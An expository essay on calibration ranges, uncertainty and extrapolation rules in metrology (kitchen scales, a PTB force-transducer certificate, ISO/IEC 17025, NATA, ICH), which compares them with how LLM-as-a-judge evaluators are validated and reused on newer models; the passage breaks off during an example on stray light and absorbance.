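# Calibration ranges and extrapolation rules in metrology, and what they offer for AI judges

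## Calibration of instruments and of AI judges

In metrology, the science of measurement, calibration means comparing an instrument with references of known value so that users can convert its readings into trustworthy results. Each calibration covers a limited range of values and conditions, and laboratories follow rules about what a user may claim outside that range. AI researchers face a related difficulty when they use language models to grade the outputs of other language models. They check these AI judges against human labels on one collection of outputs, then rely on the judges to grade outputs from newer and more capable models.

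### A kitchen scale and a set of weights

Suppose a cook wants to know the mass of a bag of flour. That mass is the *measurand*, the quantity one intends to measure. The number on the scale's display, say 902 g, is the *indication*. OIML, the intergovernmental organisation that harmonises national rules on measuring instruments, gives agreed definitions of these and related terms in its *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012). The indication may differ from the flour's actual mass, so the cook needs more information to work out the mass from the indication.

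Calibration supplies it. The cook borrows weights with certified masses, which serve as *reference standards*, and reads the display at 0, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 g. UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, gives five evenly spread points as the minimum in its guidance for laboratories, *Guidance on the calibration of weighing machines* (2022). Suppose the display shows 0, 501, 1,002, 1,503 and 2,004 g, so the scale reads 0.2% high throughout. The formal definition of calibration has two steps, and these readings complete only the first, which relates known values to indications, with an uncertainty on each side. The second step uses that relation to obtain a value from an indication. The cook divides any later indication by 1.002, and the flour's 902 g becomes 900 g. OIML remarks that people often mistake the first step for the whole of calibration.

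A result also needs a statement of how far off it may be. The cook's 900 g has at least three sources of uncertainty: the certified masses are themselves uncertain, the readings scatter when the same bag is weighed repeatedly, and the display rounds to whole grams. Metrologists express each contribution as a standard deviation and, if the contributions are independent, take the square root of the sum of their squares. With 0.2 g for the weights, 0.9 g for the scatter and 0.29 g for the rounding, the total is about 1 g. Multiplying by a coverage factor, usually close to 2, gives the *expanded uncertainty*. The cook can then report 900 g ± 2 g, an interval that should contain the true mass with a probability of about 95%. The factor is larger when the scatter is estimated from few readings. For five readings, the table in the UKAS guide gives 2.87.

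According to UKAS, the uncertainty on a calibration certificate applies only to the values measured during the calibration, and users should not take it as the largest error the machine will make in use. Draughts, vibration and temperature can shift the display while the flour stays the same. Metrologists call such a factor an *influence quantity*, meaning that it changes the relation between indication and result without changing the measurand. The UKAS guide tells laboratories never to send a weighing machine away for calibration, because the results will not hold after the machine is moved. A calibration therefore applies only to one instrument, under stated conditions and over a stated interval of values.

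Somebody also had to establish the masses of the borrowed weights. A calibration laboratory compared them with better weights, which were themselves calibrated through a chain of comparisons going back to the weights of a national institute. A measurement result has *traceability* if an unbroken, documented chain of this kind connects it to a reference. Every link adds uncertainty. In *Metrological Traceability*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Possolo, Bruce and Watters caution that using an instrument calibrated by NIST does not by itself make a result traceable to NIST's standards, because whoever provides the result must document the whole chain. They also caution that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for the job.

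### Adjustment, verification and a second meaning of the word

Many electronic scales have a button marked "Cal" that resets the electronics so that the display shows the right number for an empty pan and for one built-in weight. In metrology this is called *adjustment*, which changes the instrument, whereas calibration only determines how the instrument behaves. An adjustment usually invalidates any earlier calibration.

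*Verification* means providing evidence that an item meets a stated requirement, such as the legal limit on a pharmacy scale's error. The item either passes or fails. Between calibrations, laboratories also place the same check weight on a scale from time to time to see whether the reading has changed. The check weight's mass need not be known, and UKAS notes that using a check weight does not calibrate the scale.

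Machine-learning researchers use "calibration" differently. They call a model calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied this and four related measures to 14 models acting as judges. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained a small linear model on judges' internal states to produce better confidence estimates.

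Either property can exist without the other. A judge that chose between two answers by tossing a coin, and always reported 50% confidence, would have perfectly calibrated confidence, but its verdicts would be no better than chance. A kitchen scale reports no confidence, but a cook can still calibrate it. Confidence calibration also has a problem of range. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a correction to a judge's confidence, fitted on one task, still works on another.

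### What an AI judge is and how people check it

An AI judge is a language model, together with its prompt, grading instructions (the rubric) and settings, used to grade the outputs of other models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) lists the inputs as one or more items to evaluate, a criterion such as fluency or safety, and optionally a reference answer. The judge returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. The verdict may be pass or fail, a score such as 1 to 5, or a preference between two answers to the same question. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu et al., 2025) describes preferences between two answers as the dominant form. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and as a reward signal when training them.

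Researchers test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a set of outputs, called the *calibration set*. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models this way. Three expert annotators scored each of 1,994 answers 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how well it matched a reference answer, and the models did the same. The team first computed the correlation between each judge's scores and the average human score. Correlation is a weak test, because a judge can rank answers just as people do and still score them all too low. In the team's illustration, a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low reaches a correlation of 0.95.

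So they added Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If *P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *P*ₑ the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

The correction for chance agreement can be large. If a judge and a human each pass 80% of answers and give the same verdict on 80%, chance alone would make them agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is only 0.375. Han and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of human annotators. Of the 54 judges, 27 passed the correlation test and agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better. In metrological terms, this is closer to verification than to calibration, because it establishes which judges meet a requirement but gives no rule for converting their verdicts into a result.

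Two numbers describe how accurately a pass-or-fail judge grades. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a simulated judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If this judge grades a model that answers half of all questions correctly, it passes 45% of the outputs rightly and 15% wrongly, so the model appears 60% accurate. A model that is right 90% of the time appears 84% accurate. The same judge therefore overstates the weak model's accuracy and understates the strong model's. Someone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct for this. How well the correction works depends on Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 0.6 for this judge, 0 for one that guesses and 1 for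 a perfect one.

The labels are a less reliable reference than certified weights. Chehbouni and colleagues trace how many researchers have used SummEval, a 2021 collection of machine-written news summaries, to validate judges. The original annotators compared five summaries side by side and rated each from 1 to 5. Later studies asked judges for scores from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or for a preference between two summaries, and some did not give the judge the original definition of fluency. A correlation between numbers produced in such different ways is hard to interpret.

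### Judges as measuring instruments

Several 2026 papers call AI judges measuring instruments, though they draw on different traditions. The usage closest to a calibration laboratory's is in *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which engineers at Meta use a judge to decide whether posts match what users of the social network Threads have asked to see. They hold that any validation applies to the complete instrument, by which they mean the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, threshold and decoding settings (the rules by which the model picks its words).

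To check the judge, Wang and colleagues drew 300 verdicts from 48,876 logged in one week of July 2026 and had people rate the same items without seeing the verdicts. The first three human ratings agreed on 118 items, a further rater settled 178, and the team set aside the other four for lack of evidence. When the judge's verdict was "Relevant", the human label matched it 94.4% of the time, with an interval from 88.8% to 98.9%. The team claims this for one cut-off and one population of requests, and warns that such agreement does not calibrate the judge at a new cut-off.

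In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) measure a judge's preference between two identical answers, which they compare to dark current, the signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. They too count a judge as new if any component changes, including the software that reads its verdict. On 102 fresh items, two judges, each tested under two sets of instructions, never preferred one copy over the other. But a zero reading is no evidence that an instrument responds properly to a real signal, since under the stricter instructions the same judges picked the better of two different answers only 59% and 79% of the time.

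The third tradition comes from psychology and the other social sciences, where the main worry is *validity*, or whether scores reflect the concept they are supposed to reflect. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a judge that passes every consistency test to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They edited scientific claims, changing either only the wording or how far the claim went beyond its evidence, and human annotators decided which edits should alter the verdict. Seven judges, compared at a similar level of consistency, kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have altered it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. Hardly anyone asks whether a kitchen scale measures mass, but whether a judge measures the intended concept is an open question, and consistent verdicts don't answer it.

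### Older labels, newer models

People can label only outputs that already exist. The answers in the set that Han and colleagues used came from versions of Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Nemotron, all released in 2024. SummEval is older still. Its 1,600 summaries came from 16 summarisation systems dating from 2021 or before, yet *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (October 2026) used 17 language models to rate them. Reusing such a set makes sense because collecting several human ratings for every item is expensive. But AI judges are mostly used to rate the outputs of current models, which may differ from the labelled ones in style, in difficulty and in the kinds of mistake they contain.

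Singh and colleagues tested whether the difference matters. They sorted language models into a weaker, older group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems at the first attempt, and a stronger, newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. They built pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution from each group's answers, trained judges on the weaker group's pairs, and compared the judges' accuracy on new pairs from both groups. On the mathematics problems, every judge did worse on the stronger models' answers with all three training methods.

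Part of that drop could arise because stronger models' errors are harder for any judge to spot, but this cannot explain all of it, because judges retrained on the stronger group's answers did better on them. The experiment tested judges trained on older outputs, whereas many judges in use are general-purpose models that nobody has trained for the task. For those judges, the age of the labels affects only what users know about them, not how they behave. A sensitivity of 0.9 measured on last year's outputs may not hold for this year's, and the old labels alone cannot show whether it does. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that carrying a judge's calibration over from one setting to another saves labelling costs but is justified only if the calibration is effectively the same in both.

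## How a calibrated range is documented

To judge whether a calibration still holds in a new setting, a user has to know the original setting. Calibration laboratories record it on a certificate, which lists the values they compared, the equipment they used and the conditions in the room.

### What "range" can mean

An instrument's range may mean what its display can show, what its maker promises or what a laboratory has checked. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* helps to distinguish these meanings. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), in which OIML and seven other international organisations take part, writes the vocabulary. The definitions below follow a draft of its fourth edition (JCGM, 2023).

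Suppose the cook's kitchen scale can display anything from 0 to 3,100 g. This range, bounded by the lowest and highest readings it can show, is its *indication interval*. Some scales also have a switch with one setting for loads up to about 500 g and another for up to about 3 kg. Each setting has a *nominal indication interval*, whose rounded limits are used to name the setting. Neither interval is a measure of accuracy, since a scale can show 3,050 g and be wrong by 100 g.

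The *measuring interval* is the set of values that an instrument can measure with a specified uncertainty. If the scale can weigh loads up to 3,000 g to within 3 g, its measuring interval for that uncertainty runs from 0 to 3,000 g. If a cook needs to weigh ingredients to within 1 g, the interval may be much shorter. JCGM notes that some fields call this the measuring range.

*Rated operating conditions* are those an instrument needs in order to perform as designed. The manufacturer typically specifies them, usually including an interval for the measured quantity and one for each influence quantity. A kitchen scale might be rated for loads up to 3 kg at 10 to 35 °C. *Reference conditions* are those prescribed for testing an instrument's performance or comparing results, perhaps 20 to 22 °C for the scale. In some usage they are the conditions under which the instrument's uncertainty is smallest,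 so an uncertainty figure obtained under them may be too low for a hot kitchen. *Limiting operating conditions* are the extremes an instrument must survive undamaged, such as a 5 kg load on the scale, but it may not measure correctly under them.

"Calibrated range" has no entry of its own. In practice, it means the span of values over which somebody compared one instrument, identified by its serial number, with a reference on a particular date and under stated conditions. It is usually narrower than the measuring interval, which a maker can state for a whole model line. The cook borrowed weights only up to 2,000 g, so the calibrated range stops there, although the maker promises 3 g accuracy up to 3,000 g.

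The new edition keeps these distinctions. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee agreed in January to put a final draft to a six-month vote, with only editorial changes possible before publication. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) opened its own vote on the text, with a voting period of 21 April to 14 July. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) keeps all six entries but renumbers them, so that measuring interval, for example, moves from 4.7 to 4.18. Compared with the third edition, as listed in JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the draft drops the separate entry for the "range" of a nominal indication interval and adds a general entry for operating conditions. The meaning of rated operating conditions is almost the same as in the third edition, where JCGM already tied them to performance as designed and to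 intervals for the measured and influence quantities.

### A certificate for a force transducer

In 2022 PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, calibrated two force transducers for its new machine, which applies known torques to the sensors used on wind turbine test benches. A force transducer deforms slightly under load and turns the deformation into an electrical signal. Each transducer has a capacity of 1,200 kN, roughly the weight of 120 tonnes. *Metrologische Charakterisierung einer Drehmoment-Normalmesseinrichtung im MN·m-Bereich* (Geva, 2025), a dissertation on the machine, reprints the calibration certificates in an appendix.

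PTB put the range, a tensile force of 80 kN to 850 kN, at the top of the six-page tension certificate for the first transducer, directly under the name of the device. The same page has the maker, type and serial number, the date of calibration (1 July 2022) and a note that the results relate only to the item calibrated. PTB also forbids reproducing the certificate in part without its permission. The rule makes sense because someone who copied only a figure from page five would leave out the conditions on page two.

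The 850 kN ceiling is below the device's capacity of 1,200 kN but above the largest tension expected in use. The two transducers hold the ends of a lever about 5 m long, whose weight presses on each with about 180 kN. Geva calculates that at the machine's full torque, one transducer is under 1,168 kN of compression and the other under 828 kN of tension. PTB calibrated the first transducer in compression up to 1,200 kN on a larger machine and issued a separate certificate for it, so that device has two calibrated ranges, one for each direction of force.

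On the second page, PTB describes how it did the calibration. The procedure comes from ISO 376, *Metallic materials*, a standard for the instruments that laboratories use to check testing machines. The reference is a force standard machine whose forces have an expanded uncertainty of at most 0.002%. PTB identifies the indicator, which amplifies and displays the transducer's signal, by type and serial number. It also lists the 5 V supply voltage, the 0.10 Hz filter that smooths the reading, the cable lengths and the mounting parts, including two ball nuts and two extension rods. A change in any of these could change the reading even if the force stayed the same.

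The third page gives the temperature as 11.9 °C. This may be a misprint, since it is very low for a laboratory and the compression certificate, from a week later, gives 20.6 °C. A user whose hall is at 21 °C can query the figure only because PTB printed it. The certificate then gives the transducer's signal without load and the results of a test for creep, the slow change in a reading under constant load. At full load, the reading changed by 0.005% between 30 and 300 seconds.

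The fourth page lists the readings. PTB applied eleven forces, from 80 to 800 kN in steps of 80 kN and then 850 kN. It applied them twice in increasing order, then turned the transducer to 120° and applied them in increasing and decreasing order, and did the same at 240°. This design separates three kinds of scatter. Repeating a series without moving the transducer gives the repeatability, turning it gives the reproducibility, and comparing the readings under increasing and decreasing force gives the *reversibility error*.

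So far PTB has done only the first step of a calibration, relating known forces to indications. The fifth page supplies the second step, an equation that turns an indication back into a force. For a rising load,

*F* = 444.5844 *X* + 0.067 *X*² − 0.0277 *X*³,

where *F* is the force in kN and *X* is the reading in mV/V, or thousandths of a volt of signal per volt of supply, after subtracting the reading without load. A reading of 0.9 mV/V gives 400.16 kN. The certificate's expanded uncertainty near this force is 0.021%, or about 0.08 kN. If the load may have been falling, the uncertainty is 0.053%, or about 0.21 kN. PTB provides a second equation for falling loads.

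The equation also covers forces between the eleven that PTB applied, such as 400.16 kN, so the calibration applies to the whole range from 80 to 850 kN. The fitted curve differs from the measured averages by at most 0.005%, and PTB includes this interpolation error in the uncertainty.

### A better class over a narrower range

Many users want a grade rather than a list of uncertainties. An *accuracy class* is a group of instruments that meet stated requirements meant to keep errors and uncertainties within limits under specified conditions. ISO 376 has four classes, which from best to worst are 00, 0.5, 1 and 2. The class depends on whether the owner intends to use the transducer only at the calibrated forces or also at forces between them, and only with rising loads or also with falling ones.

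PTB classified the transducer for five overlapping ranges, all ending at 850 kN. The classification is the same whether or not the user interpolates between calibrated forces, so the table below combines the columns for the two cases. It also gives the reversibility error PTB found at the lowest force of each range.

| Range in tension | Class, rising loads only | Class, rising and falling loads | Reversibility error at the lowest force |
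|---|---|---|---|
| 80–850 kN | 00 | 0.5 | 0.098% |
| 160–850 kN | 00 | 0.5 | 0.073% |
| 240–850 kN | 00 | 00 | 0.059% |
| 320–850 kN | 00 | 00 | 0.047% |
| 400–850 kN | 00 | 00 | 0.039% |

A user who must measure falling loads can claim class 0.5 from 80 kN or class 00 from 240 kN. The transducer and the measurements are the same in every row, and only the starting point of the claimed range changes. The worst point in a range determines the range's class. Here that point is at the bottom, where the readings for rising and falling loads differ most in relative terms. If the user measures only rising loads, this error does not count, and the transducer is in class 00 throughout.

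The compression certificate follows the same pattern. When falling loads are included, the transducer reaches class 00 only at 480 kN and above, and its reversibility error at 480 kN is 0.060%. Together, the two certificates imply that the class 00 limit for reversibility error is between 0.060% and 0.073%.

Quoting a narrower range does not improve any single measurement. At 800 kN, the uncertainty for rising and falling loads is 0.023%, whichever row of the table the owner quotes. Geva therefore prefers an uncertainty that varies with the force. The uncertainty never exceeds 0.16% in any calibration of either transducer, but Geva considers that figure unsuitable for the whole range because the uncertainty near full load is far smaller. PTB's certificate includes a formula that gives an approximate uncertainty at any force in the range. JCGM likewise cautions that an accuracy class alone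 does not show that an instrument is fit for a purpose.

The class also depends on the calibration date. When PTB calibrated the same transducer in tension one day earlier, on 30 June, it reached class 00 for rising and falling loads only from 400 kN upwards. According to Geva, transducers are known to perform less well at first and to settle after several loadings to full capacity. Someone with only the 30 June certificate would have had to exclude the range from 240 to 400 kN from class 00 work.

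### Why a range has a lower limit

A calibrated range has a lower limit as well as an upper one. Too heavy a load can break an instrument. Small loads do no damage, but their relative uncertainty is larger because part of the uncertainty stays about the same whatever the load. For example, an uncertainty of 2 g is 0.2% of a kilogram of flour and 40% of 5 g of yeast.

PTB's figures show the same effect. For rising and falling loads, the expanded uncertainty is 0.118% at 80 kN and 0.020% at 850 kN. In kilonewtons, the uncertainty stays between about 0.09 and 0.22 kN over the whole range. Geva explains that the maker optimises such transducers for forces near their capacity, and that the resolution does not become finer for small forces. In both tension and compression, PTB's lowest calibrated force is about a tenth of its highest.

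An error in the zero reading also has the largest relative effect at the bottom of the range. Normally a user reads the unloaded transducer just before a measurement and subtracts the result. Geva cannot do this because the lever's weight always rests on the transducers, so Geva takes the zero reading from the certificate. That reading was −0.009678 mV/V in tension and −0.017969 mV/V in compression, with the compression reading taken a week later on a different machine with different fittings. The difference corresponds to about 3.7 kN, which would be an error of 0.4% at 850 kN but 4.6% at 80 kN. Geva therefore uses the tension zero for pulling forces and the compression zero for pushing forces.

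A lower limit of this kind differs from a *detection limit*, and JCGM warns against confusing them. The detection limit is the smallest amount that a procedure can reliably distinguish from zero. A kitchen scale may detect a 3 g envelope but not weigh it accurately enough to work out the postage.

### Why the indicator is part of the range

PTB recorded the indicator's serial number because it had calibrated the transducer and the indicator together. ISO defines the instrument as the whole assembly, from the transducer to the indicator. The transducer supplies only a weak electrical signal, which two indicators may turn into different numbers. In that case, PTB's equation gives wrong forces unless somebody has compared the indicators. Wang and colleagues' rule that a validation applies to the complete AI judge follows the same reasoning.

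Geva faced this problem because PTB calibrated with a precision indicator, whose uncertainty was about ten parts in a million, while the torque machine has its own amplifiers. To make the two comparable, Geva disconnected the transducers and fed the amplifiers from a *bridge standard*, a network of precision resistors that imitates a transducer's signal. The amplifiers' zero readings were off by 0.8% to 1.1% of full scale. After subtracting these offsets, Geva still found deviations of up to 0.0035 mV/V. The largest corresponds to about 1.6 kN, about seven times the largest uncertainty on the tension certificate.

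Geva corrected the deviations with a straight line for each amplifier. Even so, the amplifiers account for about a tenth of the variance in the machine's result at full torque. Geva recommends calibrating the whole chain together in future, which would mean carrying the machine's amplifiers to the force standard machines.

The bridge standard also has a calibrated range. Its certificate covers signals from −2 to 2 mV/V, but the transducers produce about 2.7 mV/V at capacity. Above roughly 890 kN, Geva therefore had no corrections to apply and assumed that the amplifiers' uncertainty stays the same, which is the kind of step that laboratory rules restrict. The compression certificate goes up to 1,200 kN, but it doesn't extend the documented range of the whole chain, which includes only forces within the calibrated range of every device.

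### What an accreditation schedule adds

Unlike a certificate, which covers one instrument, an accreditation schedule lists the quantities a laboratory may calibrate under its accreditation. An accreditation body publishes the schedule after assessing the laboratory's competence. For each quantity, the schedule gives a range and the smallest uncertainty the laboratory may claim. Metrologists call this combination a *calibration and measurement capability*.

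The accreditation body IAS (2023), in its schedule for CATIIS, a laboratory in Bahrain, lists vacuum gauges from −0.85 to 0 bar with an uncertainty of 0.002 bar, calibrated against a digital pressure gauge. If a customer sends in a gauge whose dial goes down to −1 bar, CATIIS can issue an accredited certificate only down to −0.85 bar, however good the gauge is. The schedule gives the range within which the laboratory may calibrate, and a particular gauge's calibrated range may be shorter.

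Another entry covers standard weights. From 1 to 500 mg, the smallest uncertainty CATIIS may claim is 0.01 mg, which is 1% of a 1 mg weight and 0.002% of a 500 mg weight. It then rises in steps to 0.16 mg for a 200 g weight. A laboratory's capability can therefore depend on the value being measured, as an instrument's uncertainty does, and a single number for the whole range would hide this.

The uncertainty listed in a schedule is a minimum, because imperfections in the customer's instrument add to it. When PTB calibrated the force transducer, the reference forces were uncertain by at most 0.002%, but the lowest uncertainty on the tension certificate is 0.020%, ten times as large.

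National institutes such as PTB have a similar system among themselves. On the last page of the certificate, PTB refers to an international arrangement under which the participating institutes recognise one another's certificates for the quantities, ranges and uncertainties listed in an appendix. A customer abroad can look up whether PTB's claim about a force of 850 kN is covered.

### The items in a complete range statement

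Going by PTB's certificate, a complete statement of a calibrated range contains:

- the instrument's maker, type and serial number, and those of every other device in the chain, such as the indicator;
- the quantity and its direction, for example tensile force;
- the lowest and highest values, the values actually compared in between, and whether the user may interpolate;
- the procedure, including waiting times, mounting positions and whether the load was rising or falling;
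- the reference standard and its uncertainty;
- the settings, such as supply voltage and filter;
- the conditions, such as temperature, cables and mounting parts;
- the equation that converts indications into results, with the zero reading;
- the expanded uncertainty at each value, with its coverage factor;
- the accuracy class for each part of the range and each kind of use, if the procedure has classes;
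- the laboratory, the place and the date of calibration. PTB sets no expiry date, and Geva plans to have the transducers recalibrated every two years.

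## Why laboratory rules restrict extrapolation

A calibration equation gives an answer for any reading, even one far outside the calibrated range. PTB's equation for the force transducer in tension covers 80 to 850 kN. For a reading of 2.7 mV/V it gives about 1,200 kN, and for 11.25 mV/V it gives about 4,970 kN, roughly four times the transducer's capacity. The calculation includes no warning, so any limit has to come from rules about what a laboratory may claim. Some of these rules are mandatory and others are advisory, and few mention extrapolation.

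### What the general standard requires

Accreditation bodies assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). The standard is voluntary, but a laboratory must meet its requirements to be accredited. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission.

The standard limits extrapolation through general duties rather than an explicit ban. One of these duties is *validation*, which means showing that a procedure meets requirements adequate for its intended use. ISO/IEC give the example of a procedure ordinarily used to measure nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. Good results in water do not show that the procedure works in serum, and by the same reasoning, good results up to 850 kN do not show that a transducer measures 1,200 kN correctly.

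Laboratories must also evaluate the uncertainty of every calibration and establish the traceability of their results. In its traceability policy, UKAS (2019) accepts a result as traceable only if, among other things, the equipment has had "a calibration of suitable coverage". UKAS warns that traceability "may not be assured" if the calibration covers too little.

These duties put the burden of proof on the laboratory. To report a force of 1,200 kN from a calibration that ends at 850 kN, it would have to show that the procedure works at 1,200 kN, state the uncertainty at that force and document the link to a reference. The standard does not specify how to do this, which fits the 2017 edition's replacement of some prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones.

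### What accreditation bodies add

Accreditation bodies long coordinated their policies through the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). Every signatory to its mutual recognition arrangement must implement ILAC's policies on traceability and uncertainty (Wright and Knake, *Traceability*, 2013). Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over ILAC's role on 1 January 2026 (International Bureau of Weights and Measures, *Global ACI*). ILAC's policies stay in force for evaluating accreditation bodies until the new organisation adopts its own (Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, *Approved Resolutions Second General Assembly*, 2025).

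ILAC's (2020) policy on uncertainty requires the accreditation schedule of every calibration laboratory to state a measurement range. If the schedule also gives the uncertainty as a range, the laboratory must make sure that linear interpolation gives the right uncertainty for values in between. A value outside the scheduled measurement range is outside the laboratory's accreditation, so a rule on extrapolation is hardly necessary, and the policy's requirements do not mention it. BIPM has a similar rule for national institutes, which must state the range of each capability. An institute that can measure only one value enters it as both the lower and the upper limit.

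The *ISO/IEC 17025 Standard Application Document* (2024) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, covers both testing and calibration laboratories. It states that "accreditation cannot be given for extremes of the test or measurement range" if the laboratory reaches them by extrapolating beyond its lowest and highest calibration points. NATA's *Calibration ISO/IEC 17025 Appendix* (2018) has a softer version of the rule, beginning with "Nominally". The appendix also permits interpolation if the laboratory includes a suitable contribution for it in the uncertainty.

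NATA's rule withholds accreditation but does not forbid the measurement. An accredited laboratory may include results from outside its accreditation in the same report as accredited ones, if it states in a note that the accreditation does not cover them. A customer who needs a figure for 1,200 kN could therefore still get one, but it would not be accredited.

### Limits in the standards for particular methods

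Standards for particular kinds of measurement can set the range more precisely. In PTB's classification of the force transducer under ISO 376, every range begins and ends at a force that PTB had applied, so an owner who wants a class at 900 kN needs a new calibration.

Drug developers work to a similar limit when they measure how much of a drug is in a patient's blood. They follow *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), a guideline from ICH, the international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines. The laboratory adds known amounts of the drug to drug-free samples of the same fluid, at six or more concentrations, and fits a curve to the instrument's responses. The lowest and highest of these concentrations define the calibration range. When the laboratory uses the curve to calculate these concentrations from the responses, the results should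 be within 15% of the true values, or 20% at the lowest concentration. If a patient's sample is too concentrated, the laboratory can dilute it into the range.

ICH also sets limits on conditions other than concentration. A laboratory should have tested freezer storage for at least as long as it keeps patients' samples frozen, and at least as many thaws as those samples go through. The test samples should match the patients' samples, including the additive that stops the blood from clotting, because other substances in a sample can change the instrument's response to the same amount of drug. ICH recommends checking for this effect in relevant groups of patients, such as people with liver disease.

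ICH accepts departures from these recommendations with a scientific justification, and it encourages developers to consult regulators about significant changes. Developers have good reason to consult them, since the measurements support decisions about drug approval.

The table compares the status of the main texts and what they imply for values outside the calibrated range.

| Text | Status | Values outside the range |
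|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Binding on accredited laboratories | No ban by name, but the duties of validation, uncertainty and traceability still apply |
| ILAC's uncertainty policy | Binding on accreditation bodies that signed its arrangement | The schedule must state a range; no rule on extrapolation |
| NATA's 2024 criteria | Binding on laboratories accredited by NATA | No accreditation for extremes reached by extrapolation |
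| UKAS's traceability policy | Applied by UKAS in accrediting laboratories | Traceability may not be assured |
| ICH's drug assay guideline | Advisory, with departures needing justification | The range ends at the lowest and highest known concentrations |

### A ban, a declaration or a larger uncertainty

A rule can restrict extrapolation in three ways. It can ban a claim, as NATA does for accredited results. It can require the laboratory to declare what the calibration left out. Or it can permit the claim with a larger uncertainty.

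UKAS's guidance document *Reporting calibration results* (2025) gives an example of a declaration. If a calibration leaves out major parts of an instrument's specification, UKAS recommends the words "Limited Calibration" on the label. A laboratory that certifies that an instrument meets its specification without reporting the measured values should describe the calibration points for which this holds. A reader can then see that a pass at 100 and 200 °C does not cover 400 °C.

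NATA's rule permits interpolation with a larger uncertainty. To extrapolate on the same terms, a laboratory would have to estimate how much larger the uncertainty has become. Geva assumes that the uncertainty of the torque machine's amplifiers stays the same above about 890 kN, which may be right, but this assumption adds no uncertainty to account for the missing comparisons.

The rule on extrapolation determines who has to judge the risk. If the rule bans extrapolation, the customer never sees an accredited figure from outside the range. If the laboratory must declare that it extrapolated, the customer has to judge the risk and may know less about the instrument than the laboratory. If the laboratory may extrapolate with a larger uncertainty, it has to judge the risk itself and needs some evidence for the uncertainty it adds.

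### The argument against extrapolation

The case for these restrictions can be set out in five steps:

1. A stated uncertainty rests on comparisons between the instrument and a reference.
2. Outside the calibrated range, nobody has made such comparisons.
3. The relation between indication and measurand may change there.
4. Readings from inside the range may not reveal the change.
5. A result from outside the range therefore lacks a supported uncertainty, and so lacks traceability.

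Estimates of uncertainty do not always rest on comparisons. In a document that is mandatory for its members, the association of European accreditation bodies (EA, 2022) distinguishes two ways of evaluating a contribution to uncertainty. A *Type A* evaluation is a statistical analysis of repeated observations. A *Type B* evaluation uses other information, such as earlier data, the maker's specifications or general knowledge of how materials and instruments behave. EA holds that a well-founded Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A one, especially when the observations are few.

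The 0.29 g for rounding in the kitchen scale example was a contribution of this kind. The cook calculated it from the display's 1 g steps rather than measuring it. If every value within a step is equally likely, the standard deviation is the step width divided by √12.

A stated uncertainty rests on evidence, and comparisons with a reference are the most direct kind. A laboratory without comparisons at 1,200 kN might have other evidence, such as the maker's tests of the same model. This evidence could support an uncertainty, and knowing how steel behaves helps in estimating an error, but neither would fully restore traceability, which by definition requires a chain of calibrations.

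**Missing comparisons.** By definition, a single calibration of an instrument includes no comparison with a reference outside the calibrated range. But there may be related comparisons. An engineer who wants to extrapolate the tension calibration knows from PTB's compression calibration that the transducer can bear 1,200 kN in one direction and how its signal behaves there. However, the two zero readings differ by 3.7 kN, so a user who substituted one calibration for the other could be off by that much.

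The relation between an instrument's signal and the quantity it measures can change outside the instrument's range. A detector may *saturate*, so that its signal stops rising although the measured quantity still does. Metal may *yield*, meaning that it bends permanently. A relation that looks straight over a short range may also turn out to be a curve.

A calculation shows how saturation works. Chemists often measure the concentration of a dye by shining light through a solution. According to the Beer–Lambert law, each layer of solution absorbs the same fraction of the light that reaches it. The *absorbance*, which is minus the base-10 logarithm of the fraction of light that gets through, is therefore proportional to the concentration. A tenth of the light gets through at an absorbance of 1, and a thousandth at an absorbance of 3.

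Suppose that a little stray light, equal to 0.1% of the lamp's light, reaches the detector without passing through the solution. The instrument then shows these values:

| True absorbance | Absorbance shown | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 | −0.4% |
| 2 | 1.96 | −2% |
| 3 | 2.70 | −10% |
| 4 | 2.96 | −26% |
| 5 | 3.00 | −40% |

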